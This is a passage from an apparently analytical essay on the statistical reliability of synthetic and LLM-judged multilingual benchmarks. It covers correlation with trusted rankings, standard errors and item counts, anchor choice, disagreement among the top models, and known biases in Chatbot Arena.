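The best result in any language was 0.939, in French, with Claude's items and Llama as judge. This combination ranked six more pairs of models correctly than Claude's items with Claude as judge, but it was chosen as the best of 49 using Chatbot Arena's ranking. In Korean, the same change of judge ranked three fewer pairs correctly. A developer without a trusted ranking could not have known which judge to use.

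### MMBench-Live and its predecessor

Liu and colleagues compared MMBench-Live with an older benchmark, MMBench, whose ranking they treated as trusted. They ran six open models on both. The correlation between the models' average scores on the two benchmarks was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. The correlation for scores on individual tasks was 0.52.

Six points are very few for estimating a correlation. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.27 to 0.99. The task-level correlation uses 120 points, one for each combination of six models and 20 tasks, but it may still overstate how well the two editions agree on model rankings. Some tasks are easier than others in both editions, which is enough to produce a positive correlation even if the models' order changes within every task. A developer who wants to know which model is best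 at reading signs could therefore get different answers from the two editions.

The team also built a version with Qwen models in place of GPT. Its average scores correlate with MMBench's at 0.91, about as well as the original version's, but the top three models come out in the opposite order:

| Model | GPT-based version | Qwen-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.10% | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.04% | 80.81% |
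| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.41% | 82.45% |

The other three models are in the same order both times, so the two versions agree on 12 of 15 pairs of models but have different winners. Chance in the selection of items could easily reverse the top two in the first version. Chance is less likely to explain why Qwen3-VL trails Qwen2.5-VL by 2.7 points in one version and leads it by 2.5 in the other, because with about 5,900 items, each score has a standard error of only half a point. Self-bias may be the reason, since models from Qwen3-VL's own family helped build the version it won.

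Agreement with an older test is also weaker evidence than agreement with human judgments, because any fault the new version copies from the old one increases agreement between the two tests.

### How many items a comparison needs

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that gets half of AyaVisionBench's items right, the standard error of its score is 4.3 percentage points on the 135 items in one language and about 13 on the 15 items for a single task. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

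When two models answer the same items, only the items that one solves and the other fails can separate them. If A alone solves $b$ items and B alone solves $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose model A alone solves 20 of the 135 items in one language and model B alone solves ten. A leads by 7.4 points with a standard error of 4.0, which just misses the usual 95% criterion. Each combination of language and task has 15 items, so one answer changes a model's score by 6.7 points. With 23 languages and nine tasks, there are 207 such combinations. Even if two models were equally good, a developer who applied the 95% criterion to every combination would expect about ten false differences.

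These formulas understate the uncertainty in small cells. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that standard methods usually produce error bars that are far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case, when a model gets 15 out of 15, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 82% would get a perfect score about one time in 20. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

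Open-ended tests can need even more items. Many of them compare every model's answer with that of one fixed model, called the anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this method in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, using the 750 real user prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. A prompt can't separate two models that beat the anchor by the same margin. With o3, a very strong model, as the anchor, only 45% of comparisons were informative. The highest share was 61%, with o3 Mini as the anchor.

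They calculated that a developer needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better, if the better model wins 55% of the informative comparisons. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,370 with o3, well over the 750 available. If the better model wins 60%, a total of 250 to 340 prompts is enough.

This is consistent with the finding that 100 synthetic items were nearly as good as 500. The 22 English models ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to models with over 70 billion parameters, and it takes few items to separate models that different. A developer choosing between two finalists needs more items because the models are likely to be closer in ability.

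### Absolute scores and gaps between languages

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order in which a test ranks the models. If a trusted ranking puts model A above B and B above C, a test on which they score 95%, 94% and 93% has perfect pairwise accuracy, and so does one on which they score 60%, 30% and 5%. At most one of these sets of scores can match how often the models succeed on real requests.

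*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, includes an open-ended part that reports how often a model's answer beats a baseline model's. Changing the baseline left the order of the models much the same but shifted their win rates, so a model's win rate reflects the choice of baseline as well as the model itself.

The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Pombal and colleagues calculated pairwise accuracy separately for each language, so making the Korean items harder for every model by the same amount would not change any of the results. Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 72% in Korean. If the Korean items are eight points harder, for example because of translation errors, the model is equally good in both languages, but neither ranking would show this.

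Comparing each model's ranks across languages avoids this problem, but the synthetic tests had mixed success at reproducing the differences seen on Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B ranked fourth of 22 models in English and 16th in Chinese on Chatbot Arena, and the synthetic tests also showed a large drop, from sixth to 22nd. Qwen2-72B rose from tenth in English to third in Chinese on Chatbot Arena, but only from 15th to 11th on the synthetic tests. A developer who relied on the synthetic tests to choose a model for Chinese users would have missed one of the strongest candidates.

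### The strongest models

A synthetic test can agree with Chatbot Arena over a whole list of models but disagree about the top ones, where most decisions are made. Among Chatbot Arena's top eight English models in the study, the synthetic test ordered only 15 of 28 pairs correctly (54%), compared with 183 of 203 (90%) for all other pairs. It ranked the best model first but put the second-best, Llama 3.1 70B, ninth. The vision-language test correctly ordered all ten pairs among the top five models. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because four of those five were versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini.

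A benchmark's pairwise accuracy also changes with the models being compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their rankings of 22 newer models with Chatbot Arena's. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the average tau over all anchors was 0.48, which corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 0.74. Pairwise accuracy was 0.79 with the best anchor and 0.66 with the worst, o3. The prompts were real and mostly difficult, but they ranked these models less accurately than the synthetic English items had ranked older ones.

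The judging method differed too, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the use of an anchor can't explain most of the disagreement with people, because the anchor-based rankings agreed on about 95% of pairs with a ranking in which the same judge compared every model with every other. The judge was consistent, but its preferences differed from those of Chatbot Arena's users. The 0.857 from 2025 therefore may not apply to the models of late 2026. A developer would have to measure agreement again, with recent models and a recent judge, and report it separately for the top of the list.

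Chatbot Arena's ranking is itself flawed. *LiveBench* (2024), whose questions have objectively correct answers, has a correlation of 0.91 with it, but some models do noticeably better on one than on the other. The LiveBench team suspects that the Gemini 1.5 models did well on Chatbot Arena partly because people liked their style. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena showed proprietary models to users more often than open ones and removed fewer proprietary models, so their developers got more data on what its users prefer. A synthetic benchmark that agreed perfectly with Chatbot Arena would reproduce any resulting errors in the ranking.

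For Swahili departure boards, there may be no trusted ranking. The railway company could make a small one by having Swahili speakers compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The company's five candidate models form ten pairs. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' calculation, detecting a 60% preference takes about 153 comparisons per pair, not counting ties, or 1,530 in total. At two minutes each, that is about 51 hours.
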